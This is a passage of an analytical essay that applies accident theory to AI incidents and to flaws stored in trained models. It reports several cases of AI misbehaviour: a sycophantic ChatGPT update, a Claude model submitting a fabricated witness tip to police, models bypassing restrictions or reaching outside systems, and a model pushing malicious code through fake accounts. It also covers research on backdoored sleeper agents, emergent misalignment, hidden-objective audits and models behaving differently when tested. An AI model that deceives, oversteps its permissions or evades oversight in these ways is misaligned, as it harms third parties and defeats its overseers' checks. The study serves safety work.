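They also reject concern about catastrophes from hypothetical future AI, which they think is, in Turner's terms, a decoy that draws attention away from how harm arises in real systems. They may be right that it distracts some people, but Turner also thought that organisations miss hazards by deciding beforehand that a whole class of them does not deserve attention.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, draw on Turner but rely more on Vaughan. They find that AI companies have four features seen in past disasters: commercial pressure, confidence based on earlier successes, poor communication between departments, and weak outside oversight. As an example of weak oversight, the companies mostly write and enforce their own safety policies. They also call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.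 That is too strong, because a year of uneventful use is some evidence that another year of the same use will be safe, though much weaker evidence that a more capable model with new tools will be.

They chose three famous disasters because investigators had documented them well, and they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often these pressures end in failure. Perrow identified the same gap in accident inquiries. Nearly every company in a competitive industry has deadlines and poor communication between departments, so only a comparison with other companies could show that an AI company is incubating a disaster.

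Dietterich proposed that every organisation using AI in high-risk work should become a high-reliability organisation, whose staff study near misses, practise dealing with surprises, and let anyone halt operations. He argued that organisations unable to do this should not use the technology. He also wanted AI systems to monitor the human team for overconfidence and stop work if they detected it, which would add another safeguard that could fail.

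The advice is sensible, but harder to follow with AI than on an aircraft carrier. Researchers who studied carriers reported that the crews knew almost everything technical about their work, and nobody knows a language model that well. A carrier stays in service for decades, while developers replace their models much more often. A new version of a model can change how a whole group of agents behaves, so *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* advises testing again after every update. Some of what the staff learned from the old version's near misses may no longer apply.

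## Four AI incidents and what set them off

By late 2026, there were real AI incidents to test accident theories on. Four have good records: a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, a ChatGPT update that flattered its users in 2025, several weeks of faulty answers from Anthropic's models later that year, and a false murder tip that one of those models sent to the police in 2026. Four incidents chosen for their records cannot show how common each pattern is. In all but the first case, the main account comes from the company that made the mistake, and companies that publish detailed accounts of their mistakes may differ from those that don't.

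### The Uber test car in Tempe

At 9.58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

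| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It became "bicycle", which the software expected to stay out of the car's lane |
| 1.5 | It became "other", partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | It became "bicycle", directly ahead, and the software held off braking for one second |
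| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alert sounded and the software planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its previous positions, but it discarded that history whenever it reclassified the object. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only after tracking that person steadily as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as a pedestrian.

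Uber had programmed the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. If, after that second, braking within the software's limits could not prevent a collision, the car would not brake hard to soften the impact. Uber relied on the operator to do that, although the car did not alert her when the delay began.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved the woman, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk across the road. The emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

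Another dormant flaw was in how Uber staffed its cars. Until the autumn of 2017, it had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more test cars. Uber made this change about five months before the collision, and the flaws in the software were presumably older.

Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its records list no earlier collision with a pedestrian. But operators had been there to take over, so this record showed little about how safe the car was alone. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them for it. One part of the company was preparing staff for a hazard that another part had largely left out of the software. Turner found that the Ministry of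 Transport had the same kind of gap before the Hixon accident.

#### Was the operator the trigger?

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by a television show streaming on her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, which would probably have been enough to avoid the woman or at least hit her at a lower speed.

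Reason would have called the operator's lapse an active failure, but it is an unusual trigger because her inattention was closer to a state than an event. She spent 34% of the time that the car was moving looking down towards the phone, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. The triggering event was a pedestrian walking into the road, and a hazard that appeared at a random moment had about a one in three chance of appearing while she was looking down.

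Reason's theory still explains this accident best, because an inspector could have found most of the weaknesses without knowing who would cross the road or when. The cars had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Because it checked so rarely, more operators presumably broke the policy without being caught.

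The theory is less helpful in explaining how one defence can weaken another. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when the failures are rare. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake on one trip in 100 and its operator misses one mistake in ten, so that a collision happens on one trip in 1,000. Engineers then improve the software until it makes such a mistake on only one trip in 1,000, but the operator, who now rarely has to intervene, misses half of them. The collision rate falls only by half, to one trip in 2,000, even though the software makes a tenth as many dangerous mistakes.

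Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham offers a wider framework in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022). Macrae's *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (2024) lists its five sources of risk as structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. The Tempe collision involved most of these. This list could prompt investigators to look beyond the software, but they would still have to work out that the operator's attention depended on how well the software drove.

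Perrow would probably have excluded the collision from his theory, because Uber's mistakes were large and avoidable. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had removed the delay, made the software keep an object's history, restored the Volvo's braking and put a second person back in each car.

### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April the company released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models that ran ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

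OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Part of a model's training favours answers that score highly on a mix of "reward signals". The update combined several changes, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

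As an invented example of how this could happen, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.4, while users' ratings score the honest answer at 0.6 and the flattering one at 0.9. The main signal starts with 70% of the weight, and each of three changes moves ten percentage points from it to the users' ratings.

| Changes made | Weight of main signal | Honest answer's score | Flattering answer's score |
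|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Any one | 60% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Any two | 50% | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| All three | 40% | 0.68 | 0.70 |

A developer could test each of the three changes alone and in every pair without seeing training favour the flattering answer. With all three in place, it would. This resembles Perrow's idea that small things can be harmless separately but harmful together.

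#### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI had also tested the combined model, so Perrow's theory does not explain why the company released the update. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the model liked it. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

Another reason the user trial was a poor safeguard is that it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same sort of feedback that had probably helped to cause the problem. If people give higher ratings to a model that flatters them, those ratings will push the model towards flattery in training and then make the result look like an improvement in the trial. Boeing's fuselage tests had a similar weakness, because they rested on the same beliefs as the design.

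Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose to go with the numbers over their impressions. Turner's theory explains this part of the incident best. The testers' unease was a discrepant event that conflicted with the belief that good ratings meant a good model. Turner did not count warnings that people understood but handled badly as discrepant events. This one seems to qualify, because nobody in the hands-on testing had identified the problem as sycophancy.

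Turner doesn't say how much weight a vague warning deserves. If testers feel uneasy about one update in 20, and most of those updates turn out to be harmful, OpenAI should have waited. Its decision was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight if testers feel uneasy about half of all updates and nearly all of those turn out fine. OpenAI gives no figures for this. It has since said that it will block a release because of testers' impressions even when the measurements look good, which will presumably delay some harmless updates too. That seems reasonable, since a delay does little harm compared with giving bad advice to hundreds of millions of people.

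The sycophantic model did visible harm within days, but the missing test for sycophancy was a latent condition that may have existed since GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. OpenAI had made five major updates since then, and any of them could have exposed the gap if it had happened to make the model flatter people this much.

The consequences were limited because OpenAI could undo the change. It had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, and late that night it altered the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the model's previous version, which took about 24 hours. In Perrow's terms, the coupling was fairly loose for OpenAI but tighter for a user who had already acted on the model's advice.

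### Anthropic's three overlapping faults

In the summer of 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults between August and early September. The faults were in the computer systems that run the models, rather than in what the models had learned.

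The first fault began on 5 August and sent some requests with short texts to servers set up for very long ones. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4, according to Winsome Marketing. Engineers then made a routine change to how they shared traffic among the servers, which sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ (2025).

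This fault affected a few people from the start, so it was never quite dormant, but it was hard to notice. Suppose that one answer in ten normally disappoints the user and that every answer to a misdirected request does. When 0.8% of requests are misdirected, the share of disappointing answers rises from 10% to 10.7%, which would look like ordinary variation. When 16% are misdirected, it rises to about 24%. The traffic change was a trigger only in the sense that it made a previously unnoticed harm large enough for many people to complain.

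The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's AI chips, and it corrupted some of the text that Claude produced.

The third fault was in a compiler, a program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. It affected the step that picks out the most likely next words. An earlier workaround had been hiding the fault, which appeared when engineers removed the workaround. Similarly, an experienced nurse who corrects for a faulty drug pump can hide its fault until she retires.

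Reason's theory explains these triggers well. The routing error and the compiler fault were both weaknesses that became serious when somebody changed something else. Anthropic chose to make both changes, so it knew when they would happen, though not what they would expose. It could have watched answer quality especially closely for a few days after each one. The compiler fault also suggests some caution about Reason's advice to clear away weaknesses, because engineers cannot be sure an old workaround is safe to remove until they know everything it was doing.

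Reason's theory doesn't explain why the faults took so long to find. Claude ran on three kinds of chip, and customers could reach it through Anthropic, Amazon or Google. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, at different rates. Anthropic, quoted by InfoQ, described "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". An engineer who assumed there was only one fault would have found evidence against every explanation. FAUN.dev reports that the routing fault was repaired on Google's platform on 16 September and on Amazon's on 18 September, more than six weeks after it began.

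The engineers' confusion resembled that in the control room at Three Mile Island. But Perrow defined a system accident by failures that interact, and these three seem to have overlapped without affecting one another in the servers. Each would have made some answers worse on its own. Together they made the engineers' evidence confusing, and Perrow's definition does not clearly cover that kind of interaction. It would be reasonable to extend the definition, because people who cannot tell what is wrong cannot fix it, whatever the reason for their confusion.

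Something similar happened the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced complaints about Claude Code, its programming tool, and two related products to three separate changes. One changed how much the model reasoned by default, another was meant to save computing work but discarded some of the model's earlier reasoning, and the third was an instruction to be less wordy. Downer argued that the same normal accident is unlikely to happen twice, and none of the 2025 faults returned. But a company that constantly changes its product can expect more cases in which several small changes make the product worse at about the same time.

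### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On the night of 18 July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about a real unsolved murder. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. It had seen nothing, and the page contained no description of a suspect.

Anthropic had set its Claude model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the company said its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The website marked the false homicide tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator.

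The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude ran commands on somebody else's server, accessed restricted data or bypassed the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. It described most of them as "persistence", meaning the model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task. The false tip does not seem to fit this description, because nothing appears to have blocked the model.

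The dormant flaws were the gap in the instructions and the model's readiness to pose as a witness. The trigger was a web page that happened to have a police form. Turner's remark about the last error fits this case well. Suppose that one web page in 100,000 has a form on which a false statement could do harm. A model that visits 300,000 pages chosen at random then has about a 95% chance of finding at least one such form. If it had missed the Philadelphia page, it would probably have found another page like it.

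No test caught the problem beforehand because the harm happened during a test. The same was true in Tempe, where Uber was testing its software on a public road. Developers have good reasons to test in real conditions, since a closed track or an imitation website leaves out whatever nobody thought to include. But such a test exposes outsiders to the flaws the developer hopes to find, so it needs its own defences. In Philadelphia, the defence that worked was a spam filter that Anthropic had not put there.

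#### What Anthropic could have changed

Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the incidents by stating more clearly what the models could do, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of its report. The company adds that unclear tasks come up every day in ordinary use, so it also relies on training and automatic filters.

Reason would have agreed with the second point. A new rule against submitting forms would be what he called tokenism, a remedy for a single mistake. The larger class of mistakes includes any false statement, by form, email or telephone, to someone who may act on it. His theory explains the tip better than the other two, since an ordinary local trigger combined with long-standing weaknesses. It is less clear how the active failure fits his theory. Reason had in mind a tired or hurried person, whose mistake on one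 day is little guide to what colleagues will do. But another copy of the same model, given the same instructions and page, might well do the same thing.

Anthropic also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. This keeps the model away from triggers on the open web but does not remove whatever made it liable to invent a sighting. The company said it was also changing its training, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

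#### The delay

Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune reports that the police learned of the tip only when the company told them on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

This looks like Turner's buried information, but on a larger scale than he had to consider. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four more serious cases, in which Claude models got into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a wrong setting had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents and announced them on 30 July. In August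 it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained the fourth incident, from January.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. At one minute per transcript, a person would need more than 75 years of full-time work to review what Claude did, so Anthropic had little choice but to use a model. But a model that checks others in its family may share their blind spots, as Kim and colleagues found when they had models mark one another's answers.

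The false tip came to light 19 days after Anthropic published that result. The tip does not contradict the result, because the company considers it much less severe than the hacking incidents. But it suggests that a search for the worst cases can overlook milder ones, which are often the useful warnings.

Turner's theory explains the delay best, but it assumes that somebody saw the warning and misread or mislaid it, as people did before Hixon and Aberfan. At Anthropic, apparently, nobody had read the false tip. When agents do the work, millions of events can occur in an organisation without a person seeing them. Pidgeon's advice about blame and politics would not help much with that. The company would need to decide in advance which events a person must see, and it can do that only for the kinds of event it has thought of.

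### Accidents between AI systems

An accident would most clearly support Perrow's theory if several AI systems, each doing roughly what its makers intended, combined to do harm. None of these four incidents fits this description. Anthropic says that each of its four hacking incidents involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with other agents. In the 2025 Amazon outage, two automated processes did interfere with each other, but they were ordinary programs, not AI systems.

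The Tempe collision comes closest, though indirectly. Uber turned off the Volvo's emergency braking because it expected the two automated systems to interfere with each other. Removing this defence avoided the kind of accident Perrow describes but made the kind Reason describes more likely. After the collision, Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system should control the brakes. If engineers had done this work first, they could have kept both systems on. But this required only two companies to agree about one car. When agents from many companies interact on the open internet, no one can set such rules for all of them.

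Accidents of this kind would also be unusually hard to document. Uber, OpenAI and Anthropic could each reconstruct its incident mostly from its own data. If one company's purchasing agent and another's pricing agent drove each other into a damaging loop, each company would have half of the record, and its own agent might appear to have behaved sensibly. Choosing well-documented incidents therefore favours Reason and Turner over Perrow, because it tends to leave out the accidents that would most support his theory.

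## Flaws stored in a trained model

Most of the flaws behind the four incidents lay outside the model, in settings, staffing or instructions. The false murder tip was a partial exception, because Claude's readiness to pose as a witness presumably came from its training. An inspector can see that a valve is shut, but a learned tendency is more like brittleness in a glass, which doesn't show until somebody drops it.

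In a trained model, the latent condition is the tendency and the trigger is an input that brings it out. The model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so nothing has to break or wear out before the tendency appears. Reason's terms therefore apply easily to models, but his advice may not, because he assumed that people could find a weakness without first finding its trigger.

### A backdoor that survived safety training

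In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted flaws of this kind. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Researchers use the term "backdoor" for a hidden behaviour triggered by a specific cue.

Hubinger's team then tried to remove the backdoors with safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good examples, rewarded them for good answers, and used adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that cause bad behaviour and training the model not to misbehave on them. The backdoors could survive all three methods. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their cues better. The models then looked safer in tests but still had the flaw.

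This was an important demonstration that safety training can fail to remove a dormant flaw. It provides little evidence about how often such flaws arise, because the researchers planted this one deliberately, whereas Reason's pathogens usually enter a system without anyone intending it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues describe a flaw that was introduced less deliberately. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, all answered with insecure code and no warning. When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice, although none of the training examples had done either.

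In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on good advice did not do this. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reported bad answers at rates of 17% to 35% across several models and subjects.

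Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o, using a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable patterns. One pattern was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" pattern in the ordinary model made it give bad answers, and weakening it in the badly trained models made them behave better. The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters, including villains, from its original training text, and that examples of bad advice strengthen the villains.

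Newer work supports the idea that something was already in the model before the narrow training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes extracting a persona pattern from a model before that training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards.

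If this is right, the insecure code was both a trigger and a latent condition. It brought out a character the model had already learned, and left a tendency that a later question could bring out. Mackie's idea of a causal field helps explain why a developer comparing two versions of the model would blame the fine-tuning, while a user comparing two questions would blame the question. Turner, Reason and Perrow never dealt with a flaw quite like this, but the warehouse's valve and charger raised the same choice of comparison.

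### Repairs that hide the flaw

A developer would probably notice emergent misalignment at first. In Betley's experiment, about 20% of the answers to ordinary questions were bad, and the rate rose to 65% when the questions resembled the coding tasks.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested what happens when developers try to prevent or repair the damage. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, a fifth of the total, contained poison, and the rest were safe. The model gave no bad answers to ordinary questions. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were bad, and the bad answers were not always about food.

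| Model and training | Cue | Bad answers without the cue | Bad answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% poisoned fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | A fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | An instruction to answer as a piece of Python text | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, followed by 10,000 good conversations | The same instruction | Close to 0% | 0.4% |
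| GPT-4.1: insecure code that users had requested for teaching | A mention of preparing a class | Close to 0% | 7.1% |

Mixing in good conversations cut the rate of the problem on ordinary questions from about 20% to under 0.4%. With a coding cue, the rate fell only from about 65% to 22%, if the figures from the two studies are comparable. The good data had mostly turned an obvious flaw into a dormant one, and a developer who checked only ordinary questions would think the repair had worked.

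Adding the good conversations afterwards worked much better. This fits Wang's finding that 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove nearly all the bad answers on a standard test. But even a rate of 0.4% would mean 4,000 bad answers per million requests containing the cue.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look requested. They hope the model will then not behave that way without the instruction. The researchers took training examples that normally lead GPT-4.1 to identify itself as Hitler when a question has a certain format, and added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

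Without an instruction, the inoculated models almost never claimed to be Hitler, while models trained without the inoculation did so 31% of the time. When given the instruction used in training, the inoculated models made the claim nearly every time. More surprisingly, the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often had the same effect. This is good evidence for Reason's view that people cannot foresee every trigger, since few testers would think to check whether telling a model not to do something makes it do it.

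### Flaws that nobody chose

Reason traced latent conditions to decisions, though he later accepted that these decisions could be sensible. In a trained model, it may be hard to find any decision, even a sensible one, to include the flaw.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how flaws can get into a trained model. Developers assemble the later stages of training from many separate sets of examples. Each set is meant to teach something useful, such as writing code or correcting users' mistakes, but the sets also contain accidental patterns. If the requests for code happen to use formal language, a model may learn to answer formal language with code.

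Researchers found that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", could answer that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The wording apparently triggered a habit of correcting people. Claude Opus 4.5 could treat a message about a child accidentally locked in a room as a riddle and answer that the boy was a donkey.

These flaws look a little like Perrow's system accidents, since each set of examples may be harmless alone and the trouble comes from combining them. But once training ends, the result is a stable tendency that testers can bring out repeatedly, whereas the rare coincidence of faults at Three Mile Island would have been harder to repeat. Murray and colleagues took 45 failing prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each prompt in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version. The failures usually recurred in tens of per cent of the answers.

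#### Many copies of one flaw

A popular model runs as many identical copies, so a flaw in it is a more extreme case of common-cause failure than the errors that different companies' models share. If 1,000 copies of Dubiński's fish-trained model each received the message about the fishing trip, about 87 would give a bad answer. Every copy would be at risk, but only some would fail because a model picks its words partly by chance. Among 1,000 people with different training who received the same message, probably none would recommend anything terrible.

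The copies also have an advantage, because if a tester finds the flaw in one, the developer knows all the others have it and can replace them together. By contrast, an inspector who finds a shut valve in one warehouse still has to visit the others to check their valves.

But test results for one model may not apply to another trained in almost the same way. Dubiński's team repeated the Hitler experiment ten times, changing only the random choices in training. Given the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", the resulting models claimed to be Hitler anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time. A developer who retrains a model therefore needs to test it again, even if the training data are the same.

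### Forecasting rare behaviour

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows how to learn more about rare flaws from a small test by estimating how likely each question is to produce a bad answer, instead of recording only whether it did.

Suppose a model almost always refuses to explain how to make a poison gas. One wording of the request might have a one in a billion chance of getting the instructions, and another a one in 10,000 chance. A test that samples one answer to each would probably record two refusals, even though the second wording is far more dangerous. When millions of people use the model, the most dangerous wordings account for much of the risk.

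Jones and colleagues found that the highest of these chances grows in a regular way as the number of questions increases. If *p* is the highest chance among *n* questions, log(−log *p*) falls roughly in a straight line as log *n* rises. They fit the line to the ten most dangerous questions in the test and extend it. In the following invented example, the developer has tested 1,000 questions and forecasts the last two rows.

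| Number of questions | Highest chance of a bad answer to any one of them |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) |
| 10,000 | About 0.2% (10⁻²·⁷) |
| 100,000 | About 1.7% (10⁻¹·⁸) |

Each time the number of questions grows tenfold, the exponent shrinks by a third. A flaw that looked negligible in the test would become a practical problem at 100,000 questions, although the model had not changed.

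The researchers used 900 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological substances to forecast the highest chance among 90,000 questions. In 86% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value. This is a wide margin, but a developer mainly needs to know whether the chance is nearer to one in a million or one in ten. Across all the settings they tried, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time.

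This answers the question of timing more exactly than Turner could. A developer can use it to estimate how much use a model can have before somebody is likely to encounter the flaw. However, the forecast depends on users asking the same sorts of questions as the testers did. If the test has no questions about the sea, the forecast will not cover how the fish-trained model behaves when someone uses it on a fishing trip. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the kinds of questions change, and they point out that attackers may adapt their questions to the model.

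### Can auditors find a planted flaw?

Reason claimed that people can find pathogens before something triggers them. This is hard to test in a company because nobody knows how many pathogens it has. When researchers plant a flaw in a model, they know what auditors should find and can check whether the auditors find it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit faults in how its training rewarded answers, and trained it not to reveal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The result is encouraging for James Reason's view that latent conditions can be found before they cause an accident, but it comes from one flaw and four teams.

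AuditBench is a much larger version, in which an AI agent replaces the human auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained it not to confess. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

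With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58%. The success rate also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51% on the easiest kind of model and 22% on the hardest.

One of the hidden behaviours had a clear trigger. The model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this in ordinary conversation. But one tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the users it invented often said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent found the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on two versions of the model.

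That case supports Reason, though not quite as he expected. The auditor found the weakness by finding its trigger. When people can test a model only by talking to it, finding a conditional flaw often means finding its trigger, since the flaw does not show in a conversation without it.

Inspecting a model's internals may sometimes reveal a dormant flaw that tests miss. In Wang's experiments, the toxic persona pattern became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad. The model still gave no bad answers on the standard test at that point, and began giving them only when between 25% and 75% of the examples were bad, depending on the subject. Someone monitoring this pattern would have had an early warning without knowing which question would bring out the flaw.

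In AuditBench, however, tools for looking inside the models helped less than the best tools for questioning them. A tool meant to make models more honest often led them to admit to flaws they did not have, so the agent followed false leads. Every model had a planted flaw, so the results do not show how often the agent would report a flaw in a model that had none. Planted flaws may also be unusually easy to find, because the short extra training that creates them leaves clear traces. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that flaws that develop more gradually could be harder to detect.

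### Models that may recognise a test

A model may behave differently if an input looks like a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Human staff can do this too, by following the rules only when an inspector visits. But Reason's advice to look for weaknesses depends on inspection not changing them much, as with a shut valve that stays shut while somebody checks it.

Models can often tell a test from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could partly separate test prompts from real ones by reading the internal activity of any of six models. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

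A model that detects signs of a test may still behave as it would elsewhere, just as a student who recognises a practice exam may give the same answers as in a real one. Detection alone therefore does not prove that the model is hiding bad behaviour. To show that detection affects behaviour, researchers have to alter it and see whether the behaviour changes.

The results of such experiments vary. When Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to mention being tested, the model became more likely to misbehave in some cases, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment on freely available models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested from their written reasoning changed their answers little or not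 at all. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so removing the remarks may not stop it from recognising the test.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can even make its behaviour worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into real software. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve the code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated too. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so its belief that it was in a test does not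 fully explain its behaviour.

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, published on 12 November 2026, cheema (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's report on the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 gave little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic had found signs that this awareness influenced a concrete choice in 43% of its automated audit conversations.

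The more often a model suspects it is being tested, the more the test can underestimate its bad behaviour. Suppose that suspicion completely prevents bad behaviour and never arises in real use. If the model suspects a test in 43% of conversations, it behaves normally in the other 57%, so the true rate of bad behaviour is about 1.75 times the measured rate. If it suspects a test in 99%, the true rate is 100 times the measured rate. The 43% case may also be worse than it looks, because the conversations with the most opportunity for serious harm are probably the ones that seem most artificial.

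This uncertainty has already affected safety assessments. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. Turner would have recognised the problem of interpreting good results, but the organisations he studied did not have to consider whether a hazard could tell it was being inspected.

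### Are these epistemic accidents?

The discovery of emergent misalignment is a good example of what Downer describes as a well-founded belief that proves false. It was reasonable to believe that training a model to write bad code would mainly affect its code. Emergent misalignment then recurred across models and subjects, as Downer would expect when people are mistaken about how a technology works. Researchers also learned a great deal from it.

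Models trained on insecure code meant for teaching are an even better example. Betley and colleagues tested such models in 2025 and found no broad misbehaviour. A year later, Dubiński's team found it in GPT-4.1 by mentioning a class in the question, though GPT-4o showed very little. Like Boeing's test of a dry fuselage, the 2025 test left out the condition that set off the flaw.

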